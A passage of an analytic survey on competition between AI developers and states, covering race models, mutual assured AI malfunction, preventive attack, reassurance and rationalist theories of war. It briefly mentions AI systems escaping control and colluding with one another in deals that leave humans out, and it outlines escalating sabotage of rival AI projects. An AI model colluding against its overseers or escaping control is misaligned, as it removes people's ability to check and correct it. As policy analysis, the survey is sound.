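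Trade may therefore improve the average future without improving the worst ones much. In the formula above, good deals raise the value of the resources that do not go into threats. But if *w* is 100 and 1 percent of resources go into executed threats, the future's total value is slightly below zero even if everyone uses the other 99 percent perfectly. Someone with a *w* of 1 can reasonably see trade as the larger effect, but someone with a much higher *w* needs to know whether rivals can prevent threats.

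### Racing to be first

Competition can also cause a disaster even when nobody threatens anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works well with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

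A team gets 1 point if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is better than losing to an equally careful rival by se, so the team's expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its lower safety makes a disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop reducing safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ ≥ en.

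With more teams, each one is less likely to have won anyway, so it has less to lose by taking risks. The formula gives these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Number of teams | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

Halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. A larger μ also reduces the risk, because skill then matters more relative to cutting corners.

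Adding teams can instead lower the risk when each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that merging teams usually makes the race safer.

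In their model, the only downside of safety precautions is that they slow a team down, so a team with no competitors would be perfectly careful. A real monopolist could still be impatient or overconfident. The model therefore shows how a race can add danger, but not that a single developer would be safe.

Later models let competitors respond to one another and changed who suffers from a disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race with many rounds, in which unsafe developers move faster and save money but bear the risk of disaster alone. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public discovers a team's shortcuts and refuses to use its product. Both penalties fall only on the unsafe developer, which fits an ordinary faulty product better than an AI that escapes human control, because such an AI would harm careful developers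 too.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits forever. If that risk is low, they race. If it is moderate, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each company expects of the other. If it is high, racing no longer makes sense for either, but restraint can last. Rivals who share a serious danger may therefore hold back out of self-interest.

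Rivals would have to recognise the danger before they held back, though. A model by the research organisation RAND treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to speed up although both would be better off slowing down. It suggests that the race will continue until the sides can coordinate around a shared understanding of the risks. Two companies that both underestimate the danger could race even when Fudenberg and Koh's model would favour restraint.

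The models also differ on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found the least danger when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once, so learning that a rival is close mainly gives them a reason to take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that sees its rival speeding up can respond. Real AI companies can change course from month to month, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is more relevant to them.

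*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how the number of companies affects a race of this kind. By moving faster, each company improves its own chance of becoming the market leader but bears only part of the danger it creates. In the paper's main example, two companies put 11 percent of their computing power into making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. Three companies put in 50 percent, which raises the chance to 75 percent. Four or five put in as much as the model allows, and the chance reaches 81 percent. If three companies followed a common rule that served their joint interests, the chance would be 6 percent.

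None of these percentages is a forecast. Gan took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and adjusted the reward for speed until three companies would race as fast as he had assumed. The risk in the model depends heavily on that reward. Halving it would cut the risk with three companies from 75 to 49 percent, which is lower than the risk with two companies at the original reward.

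Companies would also slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, they would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. Gan is less hopeful about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in his model it does not slow the race.

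There is a little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and that they also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Similarly, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the company that is behind races to catch up while the leader may wait. But the participants had nothing like human extinction at stake, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to catch up than of how far a government would go.

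Rendall and colleagues apply the argument to the United States and China. They warn that a country that starts a race could lose it, that the race could lead to war, and that both countries could lose control of AI. They argue that developing AI is faster and easier without worrying about safety, and that a race leaves less time and money for safety research. A race also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. The least careful developer may decide what happens to everyone, even if most developers are careful.

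Some people argue that the United States should race to build a lead and then use some of it for safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first, and that an American government would actually use its lead for safety. They also doubt that China is trying to win a race to superintelligence, though they fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to try.

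They want both countries to improve safety and avoid a race, and do not recommend putting one power in charge. The models give some support to efforts to improve safety and avoid a race. The 6 percent in Gan's example comes from a world that still has three competing companies. Companies and states race hardest when they think coming first will decide everything, so a country that expected to remain safe in second place would have less reason to take risks. The racing argument is therefore strong against uncontrolled competition, but it does not show that a single power would be better than rivals who follow common rules.

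### Values that only want to grow

Even if every AI obeyed its owner and nobody made threats, competition might gradually push out good values. Joseph Carlsmith has asked whether agents that care about happiness, beauty or the weak can compete with agents that want only to gain power and grow.

Rival AI systems might be able to copy their competitors. An agent that wants a happy civilisation can gather resources in the same way as one that wants to make paperclips, then use them differently. If the two waste a lot on weapons, both would gain from an agreement to build fewer.

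An agent that wants only to grow is harder to deal with, because it will never want to stop and enjoy what it has, and it has no reason to accept a limit on growth. In a race to settle space, it might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Agents that wanted to live in that galaxy would have to do the same or fall behind. They might also be at a disadvantage because they refuse to lie, have fragile humans to protect, or take time to make sure their successors will share their values.

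A small disadvantage can become decisive. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 3 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent because it spends more on things it values. After 500 years, the slower group would have less than 1 percent of the total. These growth rates are invented, and no group could sustain them forever. If settled regions are easy to defend, the slower group might keep what it has.

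Growth could also favour altruists. Forethought's essay points out that people who care about the distant future have a reason to save and invest while others spend. But someone with selfish long-term goals, such as filling galaxies with shrines to himself, could save just as carefully.

It is unclear how bad a world of agents that only want to grow would be. They might eliminate consciousness because it uses resources, leaving a future with almost nothing of value. They might create suffering on a huge scale if that helped them expand. Or they might need to be so intelligent and adaptable that some consciousness, curiosity and cooperation survive. This danger is therefore better classed as permanent loss of control than as an s-risk, though it could become one.

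Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require limits on this kind of competition, but he also fears the control that such limits might involve. A power that could prevent anyone from creating or becoming an agent that never stops growing would be close to a singleton, with the same danger of permanent tyranny. Rivals with other goals could try to enforce the limits together, since all of them would lose to such an agent. But they would have to notice it and act before it became stronger than all of them combined.

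## The case that it depends on deterrence and agreements between rivals

Some writers think the number of rival powers matters less than how they deal with one another. Two countries with very powerful AI might be on the edge of war, or they might be inspecting each other's data centres under a treaty, and the first situation is far more dangerous. These writers ask whether each power can deter the others from trying to dominate, and whether it can make promises that the others believe.

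Some of these writers rely mostly on deterrence, and others on agreements. The approaches overlap, because an agreement may need threats to enforce it, and a threat works better when everyone knows what would trigger it.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known deterrence proposal is *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. States would threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that seemed likely to give its owner power over everyone else. The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

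Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons much faster than its rivals, and might even find a way around their nuclear forces. Russia would not believe an American promise to use such a system only peacefully. If the Americans lost control of it, Russia would be in danger too. A rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

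They most want to deter an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems do AI research with no humans involved. They think this could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

Sabotage would escalate in steps. A state might begin by secretly degrading a rival's training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that starting with milder sabotage gives the rival a chance to back down. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are easy targets because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

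Each side also has to see what the other is doing, especially whether it has started a recursion. At first, this information would come from spies. Later, states might verify where AI chips are and let inspectors into data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect stability because a state gains little from racing for dominance if its rivals will sabotage the project before it finishes. The state would do better to develop AI at a pace its rivals can tolerate. This only works if AI projects stay vulnerable, so Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening them against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. They hope the arrangement will hold for some years, until states can replace it with verifiable agreements.

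### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear deterrence rests largely on *second-strike forces*, weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on hidden submarines. A country that has them can wait until it is sure it has been attacked before retaliating. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence stable and doubt that MAIM shares them.

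| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable | AI improves gradually |
| Warning | Attacks are usually easy to see coming | States can hide projects, and outsiders struggle to judge how capable an AI is |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the attacker |
| Surviving a first strike | Very likely | Unknown |
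| Effect of the response | Devastation is almost certain | The owner may rebuild or move the work |
| Staying in control | Weapons do not launch themselves | AI may escape control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know what would follow an attack | Governments have not accepted the rules |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of this list is about retaliation, whereas MAIM is about acting beforehand, and an attack on a data centre stops the project whether or not anyone knows who did it. That is true of the damage, but they also want to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. An anonymous attack is a poor warning because the victim may not know whom to negotiate with.

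Because MAIM relies on acting beforehand, it can also push a state to attack early when it is uncertain about a rival's superintelligence project. If the state waits too long to sabotage the project, it may lose the ability to respond at all. Second-strike forces were meant to solve this problem for nuclear powers, which can wait after an unclear warning because they will still be able to respond.

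Even the nuclear record is hard to interpret. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear-armed great powers have never fought a full-scale war with each other. But there have been several near misses. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly considered firing a nuclear torpedo at the American ships harassing it, and several accounts credit another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, with talking him out of it. In November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had got into the live warning system. In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

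The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, so rival powers have had nuclear weapons for 77 years. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding it throughout would have been 0.99⁷⁷, or 46 percent. At 3 percent a year, it would have been about 10 percent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore good evidence against a very high annual risk, but it is also consistent with a risk of about 1 percent a year, which would have made war by now about as likely as not.

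### Whether threats of sabotage would work

Critics of MAIM doubt that states could agree on what would trigger an attack. A country could move toward recursive self-improvement in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. MIRI adds that AI companies often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign government has even less information.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague red lines can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But if someone did, the United States would know and could respond afterwards. A state enforcing a vague line under MAIM would have to act before it was too late, without knowing when that would be.

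How serious this is depends on how fast a recursion would go. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months to years between its start and superintelligence, which would leave time to react. Other critics think it could take days or weeks. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's supporters acknowledge.

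Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI objects that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when a threat is justified but needs the threat to get the inspections. It would have to threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI. That would be *compellence*, using a threat to make someone do something, and states have reason to resist it.

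Sabotage may also fail to stop a project. MIRI expects it only to cause delays, since developers can restore a saved copy of a model or restart its training. The Stuxnet computer worm, which damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises described in the MIRI essay, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace.

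Delays may not be enough to deter racing when the prize is so large. Suppose success would bring a gain of *G*, failure through sabotage a loss of *L*, and sabotage works with probability *q*. Racing is worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*G* is greater than *qL*. If the gain is ten times the loss, sabotage has to work more than about 91 percent of the time to deter anyone. *L* would be much higher for a government that feared losing everything in a war, so the danger of escalation would help make the threat effective.

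Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that even a believable threat might fail, because a country that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. This objection is strong if complying means giving up everything, but weaker if a country can keep most of its AI and only has to avoid a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja add that threats are useful even against a determined racer, because protecting a project takes money and time, and a refusal to negotiate reveals the racer's intentions.

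The threats might also not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could decide they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Governments also treat AI training as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. That norm may already be weakening, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But striking data centres in countries without nuclear weapons is much less risky than striking them on American soil.

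Hendrycks and Khoja say many of these complaints are about the race to superintelligence itself, which would tempt states to attack each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. That is a fair point, and MAIM should be compared with a race without any agreements. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, say they cannot determine whether deterrence or an unrestrained race has the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

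They also expect MAIM to be temporary. As algorithms and chips improve, developers will eventually need less hardware to surpass today's best systems, and large data centres will no longer be the obvious targets. If AI makes projects harder to hack, missile strikes might be the only way left to threaten them. Countries might also train their AIs to defeat an enemy, which could encourage the power-seeking that people worry about. But deterrence could also give safety researchers more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it unclear whether the risk from misaligned AI would rise or fall overall.

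In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the scheme. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If it does expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 percent.

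His figures also imply a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This would not necessarily lead to nuclear war, because the United States might move its work to better-protected sites. But for someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes, the 17 percent matters at least as much as the 25 percent. All three inputs are personal judgements, and small changes to them would alter both results considerably.

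### Who would attack first

MAIM's supporters mostly imagine a trailing country attacking the leader. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also consider a leader that attacks to stay ahead. Both would be preventive attacks, which a country makes because it expects its position to weaken.

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a 2025 RAND study, examines three scenarios and finds that the absolute probability of war is low. But an attack seems more likely when a state is trying to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it is trying to prevent one.

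Two countries with equally good AI might hold each other back, but the period before they become evenly matched may be dangerous. The leader may be most tempted to attack just before the other catches up, and it might also be more confident of winning because it would already have AGI to help it fight.

The study uses four variables, which the newsletter Import AI quotes: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The risk of an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think change will be rapid and the first country to get AGI will stay ahead.

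Much therefore depends on what leaders believe, whether or not they are right. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Leaders who don't understand how powerful AI might become cannot prepare for it, but leaders who do may be more willing to attack. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* is more reassuring, arguing that the military advantage of getting AGI first is easy to overstate. Armies adapt to new threats, and decisive victories between great powers are hard to achieve even with a perfect intelligence in command. Leaders who accept this would have less reason to strike first or develop AI in secret.

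### Reassuring a rival

A leading country could try to convince others that it will not use its lead to destroy them. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might do this. They call it *trampling* when a country uses overwhelming AI power to end another's existence as an independent state. They want to make preventive war less likely by showing that America would not trample other countries.

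They identify two obstacles. First, a promise made today has to hold in a world where America is far more powerful. Breaking a public promise usually damages a country's reputation, but a country that could dominate everyone might not care. An aggressive government could even make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it was strong enough. Second, governments change. Even if the current president is sincere, a successor might not be, and overwhelming power could change the aims of the people who hold it.

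It would be more reliable to make trampling difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. Their options include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI systems behave, and using hardware to prevent AIs from having certain capabilities. Delaney describes a strict version, in which American AIs would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build an AI without this rule. He suspects that the United States would not accept such a strict limit. A rival would also need proof that there was no secret AI without the rule.

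Patell and Guest concede that reassurance would be very hard if a rival were certain that America was about to gain overwhelming power. But a rival will probably doubt that such power is possible, that America is about to get it, and that America would use it to trample the rival. In an example with invented numbers, a rival that gives each of these a 50 percent chance, given the ones before, sees a 12.5 percent chance of being trampled. If American policy lowers the third figure to 20 percent, the overall chance falls to 5 percent. A rival that would go to war over a 10 percent risk would then hold back, although it still wouldn't trust America very much.

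This kind of restraint has some precedent. Patell and Guest note that at several points in the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces for stability, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) focus on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to protect its AI industry and learn to counter new military uses of AI, however fast the technology develops. A country that expects to survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack. But a protected AI industry is also harder to sabotage, so this advice conflicts with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable.

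### Building AI that can cooperate

Threats and promises between governments may not be enough if AI systems do much of the negotiating. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, sets out a research programme for AIs that help people, organisations and other AIs reach outcomes that are better for everyone. It divides the abilities these AIs need into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

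In arms control, for example, AI negotiators for two countries would first need to understand what each side wants and fears. They would also need to share credible information and bind their countries to a deal. They might need an institution, such as an inspectorate, to check that both countries keep to it. Dafoe and colleagues recognise that the same abilities can do harm. An AI that understands its opponent well, for instance, can deceive it more easily.

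*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three ways groups of AIs can fail. In *miscoordination*, the AIs share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together, like two drivers who swerve in the same direction to avoid a crash. In *conflict*, they have different goals and fail to reach a deal that would be better for all of them. In *collusion*, they cooperate when people need them to compete or check one another.

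These failures need different remedies. Better communication may be enough to fix miscoordination, because nobody gains by lying. It is less useful in a conflict, where each side may exaggerate its strength or hide its plans, so the sides also need ways to check claims and enforce deals. Better communication can make collusion worse, because it could help AIs reach the kind of deal Carlsmith worries about, one that leaves humans out.

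### When a country would choose to pause

An agreement is easier to keep if keeping it is in each country's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models whether two self-interested countries would accept a moratorium on superintelligence.

Each country either races or pauses. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that stays in control is worth 1 − W, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If anyone loses control of superintelligence, both countries get −C. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, which is 1 for a country that paused and 0.85 for one that raced. Country 1's expected payoff is:

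P(win) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + P(lose) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

Suppose the countries are evenly matched and the winner takes everything, so *W* is 1. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent when technological uncertainty is low. Its expected payoff is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), which is less than 0.5 if *C* is above about 1.6. A country therefore has no reason to break the pause if it thinks losing control would be more than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

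If the other country is already racing, however, pausing makes sense only when *C* is above 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each country will pause if it expects the other to pause and race if it expects the other to race. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of Trust. Their formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

| Situation | Both pausing can be stable | Both pausing is the only stable outcome |
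|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched, winner takes all | Above 1.6 | Above 8.9 |
| Same, with twice the technological uncertainty | Above 0.8 | Above 2.2 |
| Same as the first row, with a winner's advantage of 0.7 | Above 0.8 | Above 5.9 |
| Same as the first row, but one country has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice | Above 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

The last row shows why a clear lead can help or hurt. If *C* is 2, evenly matched countries could keep to a pause, but a country that is far behind would race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. If *C* is 5, the leader will pause whatever the other country does, and the other will then pause too. Evenly matched countries would still need to trust each other.

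In this model, a "pause" ends with one of the countries building superintelligence with no risk of losing control. Real safety work might only reduce that risk, which would make pausing less attractive. Roussel and colleagues also assume a 15 percent risk from racing, based on surveys of experts. If it were 5 percent, the 1.6 in the first row would rise to 2.9.

The model has only two countries, which choose once and agree on how bad a loss of control would be. Roussel and colleagues expect that more countries would leave less room for a moratorium. They treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a president might care more about the next election than about the country's long-term interest. A country might also reject a moratorium it wants because it cannot check whether its rival is cheating.

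Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers, new government AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. This evidence shows growing concern, but *C* is measured relative to the value of winning, and governments may also have come to value winning more. President Trump also revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

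Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a simpler table of payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. After allowing for the dangers of a race and doubts about total domination, they lower the 4 to 3 and the 2 to 1. A country unsure of its rival would still race, because racing is better if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't. Cooperation therefore needs some further benefit, and they suggest joint safety research and protection against misuse. Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks, such as misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

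Verification would be easier if an agreement applied early in the development of AI. MIRI suggests limiting the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities. But countries would then give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

The United States and China have taken only small steps in this direction. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss those risks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not limit AI development or give either country a way to check what the other was doing.

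## Why capable agents would fight instead of making a deal

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them. So for any war, there should be some agreement both sides would have preferred, and very intelligent agents should be good at finding it. The same goes for carrying out a threat, which hurts both the threatener and the target. If capable AIs always found such agreements, having rivals would be much less dangerous.

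### The puzzle of war

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave this puzzle the form that most later writers use. He set aside wars that leaders start because they are irrational, or because they get the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. He asked why rational leaders who take all of war's harm into account would still fight.

Suppose two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning the whole prize, and each side loses 10. War is worth 50 to A (60 − 10) and 30 to B (40 − 10), so any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. These deals make up the *bargaining range*. More generally, if A wins with probability *p*, and A and B lose c_A and c_B by fighting, measured as shares of the prize, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, and its width equals their combined losses.

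Fearon used this result to argue that several popular explanations of war are incomplete. Expecting to gain by fighting doesn't explain why a country goes to war, because it might gain more from a deal. In the example, A expects to gain 50 by fighting but would rather have a deal worth 60. The lack of a world government to stop wars doesn't explain why the two sides fail to agree.

Some prizes are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy site. Fearon doubted that this explains many wars, because the sides can usually compensate each other, take turns or draw lots. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and mafia bosses have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showing that a bargaining range exists even if the prize cannot be divided at all. A lottery that gives A a 60 percent chance of the prize is better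 for both sides than a war with the same odds, because it avoids the damage of fighting. Even Tomasik's gambler, who would rather have a 50 percent chance of the universe than a guaranteed half, should prefer the lottery to the war, though it is hard to get the loser to accept the result.

In this model, war is also harder to avoid when each side has less to lose by fighting. If each side loses only 2, the range of deals both prefer to war shrinks to those that give A between 58 and 62, and a small misjudgement by either side could put them outside it. A government that fights with machines instead of soldiers might expect to lose little, although a war between superintelligences could also be far more destructive than any earlier one.

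### Hidden strength

One explanation that survives Fearon's criticism is *private information*, meaning facts about one side's strength or resolve that the other side cannot check. Suppose A doesn't know how strong B is. With probability *q*, B is weak and A would win 60 percent of the time. Otherwise B is strong and A would win only 40 percent of the time. Each side still loses 10 by fighting, and A can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand.

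A weak B expects 30 from war, so it will let A have up to 70. A strong B expects 50 and will fight if A demands more than 50.

| A's demand | A's result if B is weak | A's result if B is strong | A's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | War, worth 30 | 70q + 30(1 − q) |

The larger demand is better on average whenever *q* is above one half. If *q* is 0.7, demanding 70 is worth 58 to A on average, so A makes that demand and war follows 30 percent of the time. A would rather avoid war, but it takes this risk knowingly and has not miscalculated.

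B could try to avoid the war by announcing that it is strong. But a weak B would say the same, because it would get 50 instead of 30 if A believed the claim. Fearon therefore thinks missing information does not explain war without the sides' reasons to lie, since they could otherwise just tell each other what they know.

In this example, whether war happens also depends partly on luck. Someone who knew everything A knew could say war had a 30 percent chance, but not whether it would happen. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

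The risk of war depends on how uncertain A is and how much each side would lose by fighting. If each side loses *c* by fighting, and A's chance of winning is *g* percentage points higher against a weak B than a strong one, A gambles when *q* is above 2c/(g + 2c). In the example, *c* is 10 and *g* is 20, so the threshold is one half. It falls to one third if *g* doubles to 40, and to one sixth if *g* stays at 20 but each side loses only 2. For rivals who cannot judge each other's AI, *g* would be large, so hidden progress would make war more likely unless the expected damage rose too.

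### Promises that will not hold

Wars can also happen when both sides know everything about each other. In a *commitment problem*, both sides want a deal, but one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. Powell's main example is a rapid shift in power.

Suppose A and B divide a prize of 100 now and another 100 later. A war now would settle both rounds. A has an 80 percent chance of winning today, but if it waits, its chance will fall to 20 percent. Each side loses 10 if they fight.

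War now is worth 150 to A, which is 80 percent of 200, minus 10. To keep the peace, B could give A the entire first prize. But in the second round B could get 70 by fighting (80 − 10), so it will not leave A more than 30. Peace is therefore worth at most 130 to A, so A attacks.

Both sides would prefer a different deal, in which A took all of the first prize and 60 of the second. A would have 160 instead of 150, and B would have 40 instead of the 30 it expects from war. But A knows that once B was strong, it would have every reason to break its promise to give up the 60.

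Powell's general condition is that war follows when the rising side's power grows by more than war would destroy. Here, what B can secure by fighting rises from 30 to 70, an increase of 40, while a war would waste only 20 in total. The shift has to be both large and fast. If A's chance of winning fell to 40 percent instead of 20, peace could be worth as much to A as war, and at 50 percent it could be worth more. B could also offer A enough to wait if each side lost more than 20 by fighting.

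This is the logic behind a preventive attack by a country about to lose its lead in AI. Powell finds the same mechanism in two other cases. If striking first brings a large advantage, each side may attack because it cannot trust the other to wait. And if a concession makes the other side stronger, as when an army gains high ground it could attack from, that side can come back and demand more.

Powell describes another reason to fight, which is the cost of staying armed. A state that has to spend heavily every year to deter a rival may find it cheaper to try to eliminate the threat. AIs with plans for the very distant future might have a stronger reason to do this than human governments, because it would save them many more years of spending.

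Powell gives two historical reasons to doubt that better information would end most wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years. By then, the fighters usually knew a great deal about each other's strength and tactics. In the late 1930s, as Britain learned more about Hitler, it grew more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him, and so became more willing to fight. So AIs that knew one another's strength perfectly might still fight if power was shifting quickly.

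### Other ways to miss a deal

The most complete list of causes is in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022), a series of posts from the Center on Long-Term Risk. One post, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argues informally that the list covers every way rational agents could end up in a conflict they would all rather have avoided, apart from a few implausible cases. "Rational" here means that each agent does what it expects to be best by its own values.

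| Cause | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Private information | One side cannot or will not reveal its strength or resolve |
| Inability to commit | Nobody can trust the promise that peace needs |
| An indivisible prize | The sides cannot split the prize and have no way to hold a lottery |
| A bad equilibrium | Both expect the worse outcome, and neither gains by changing course alone |
| Miscoordination | Each side acts on a reasonable guess about the other, and the guesses don't fit together |
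| Fear of being punished for cooperating | One side thinks that even a conditional offer to cooperate would provoke the other |

Fearon left out miscoordination because he assumed rational sides would settle on a good outcome if one was available. Clifton does not assume this. Suppose A and B are equally strong and want the same prize, worth 100. A war would cost each side 30, so war is worth only 20 to each. Each must commit to a demand before knowing the other's. If one demands 60 and the other 40, both get what they asked for. If both demand 40, they split the prize evenly. If both demand 60, they fight.

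Demanding 60 is better for A if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to demand only 40. B may think the same about A. Both then demand 60 and end up with 20 each. Neither misjudged the other's strength or broke a promise. The war happens because their commitments are binding. The danger grows if each hurries to commit first, which is called a *commitment race*.

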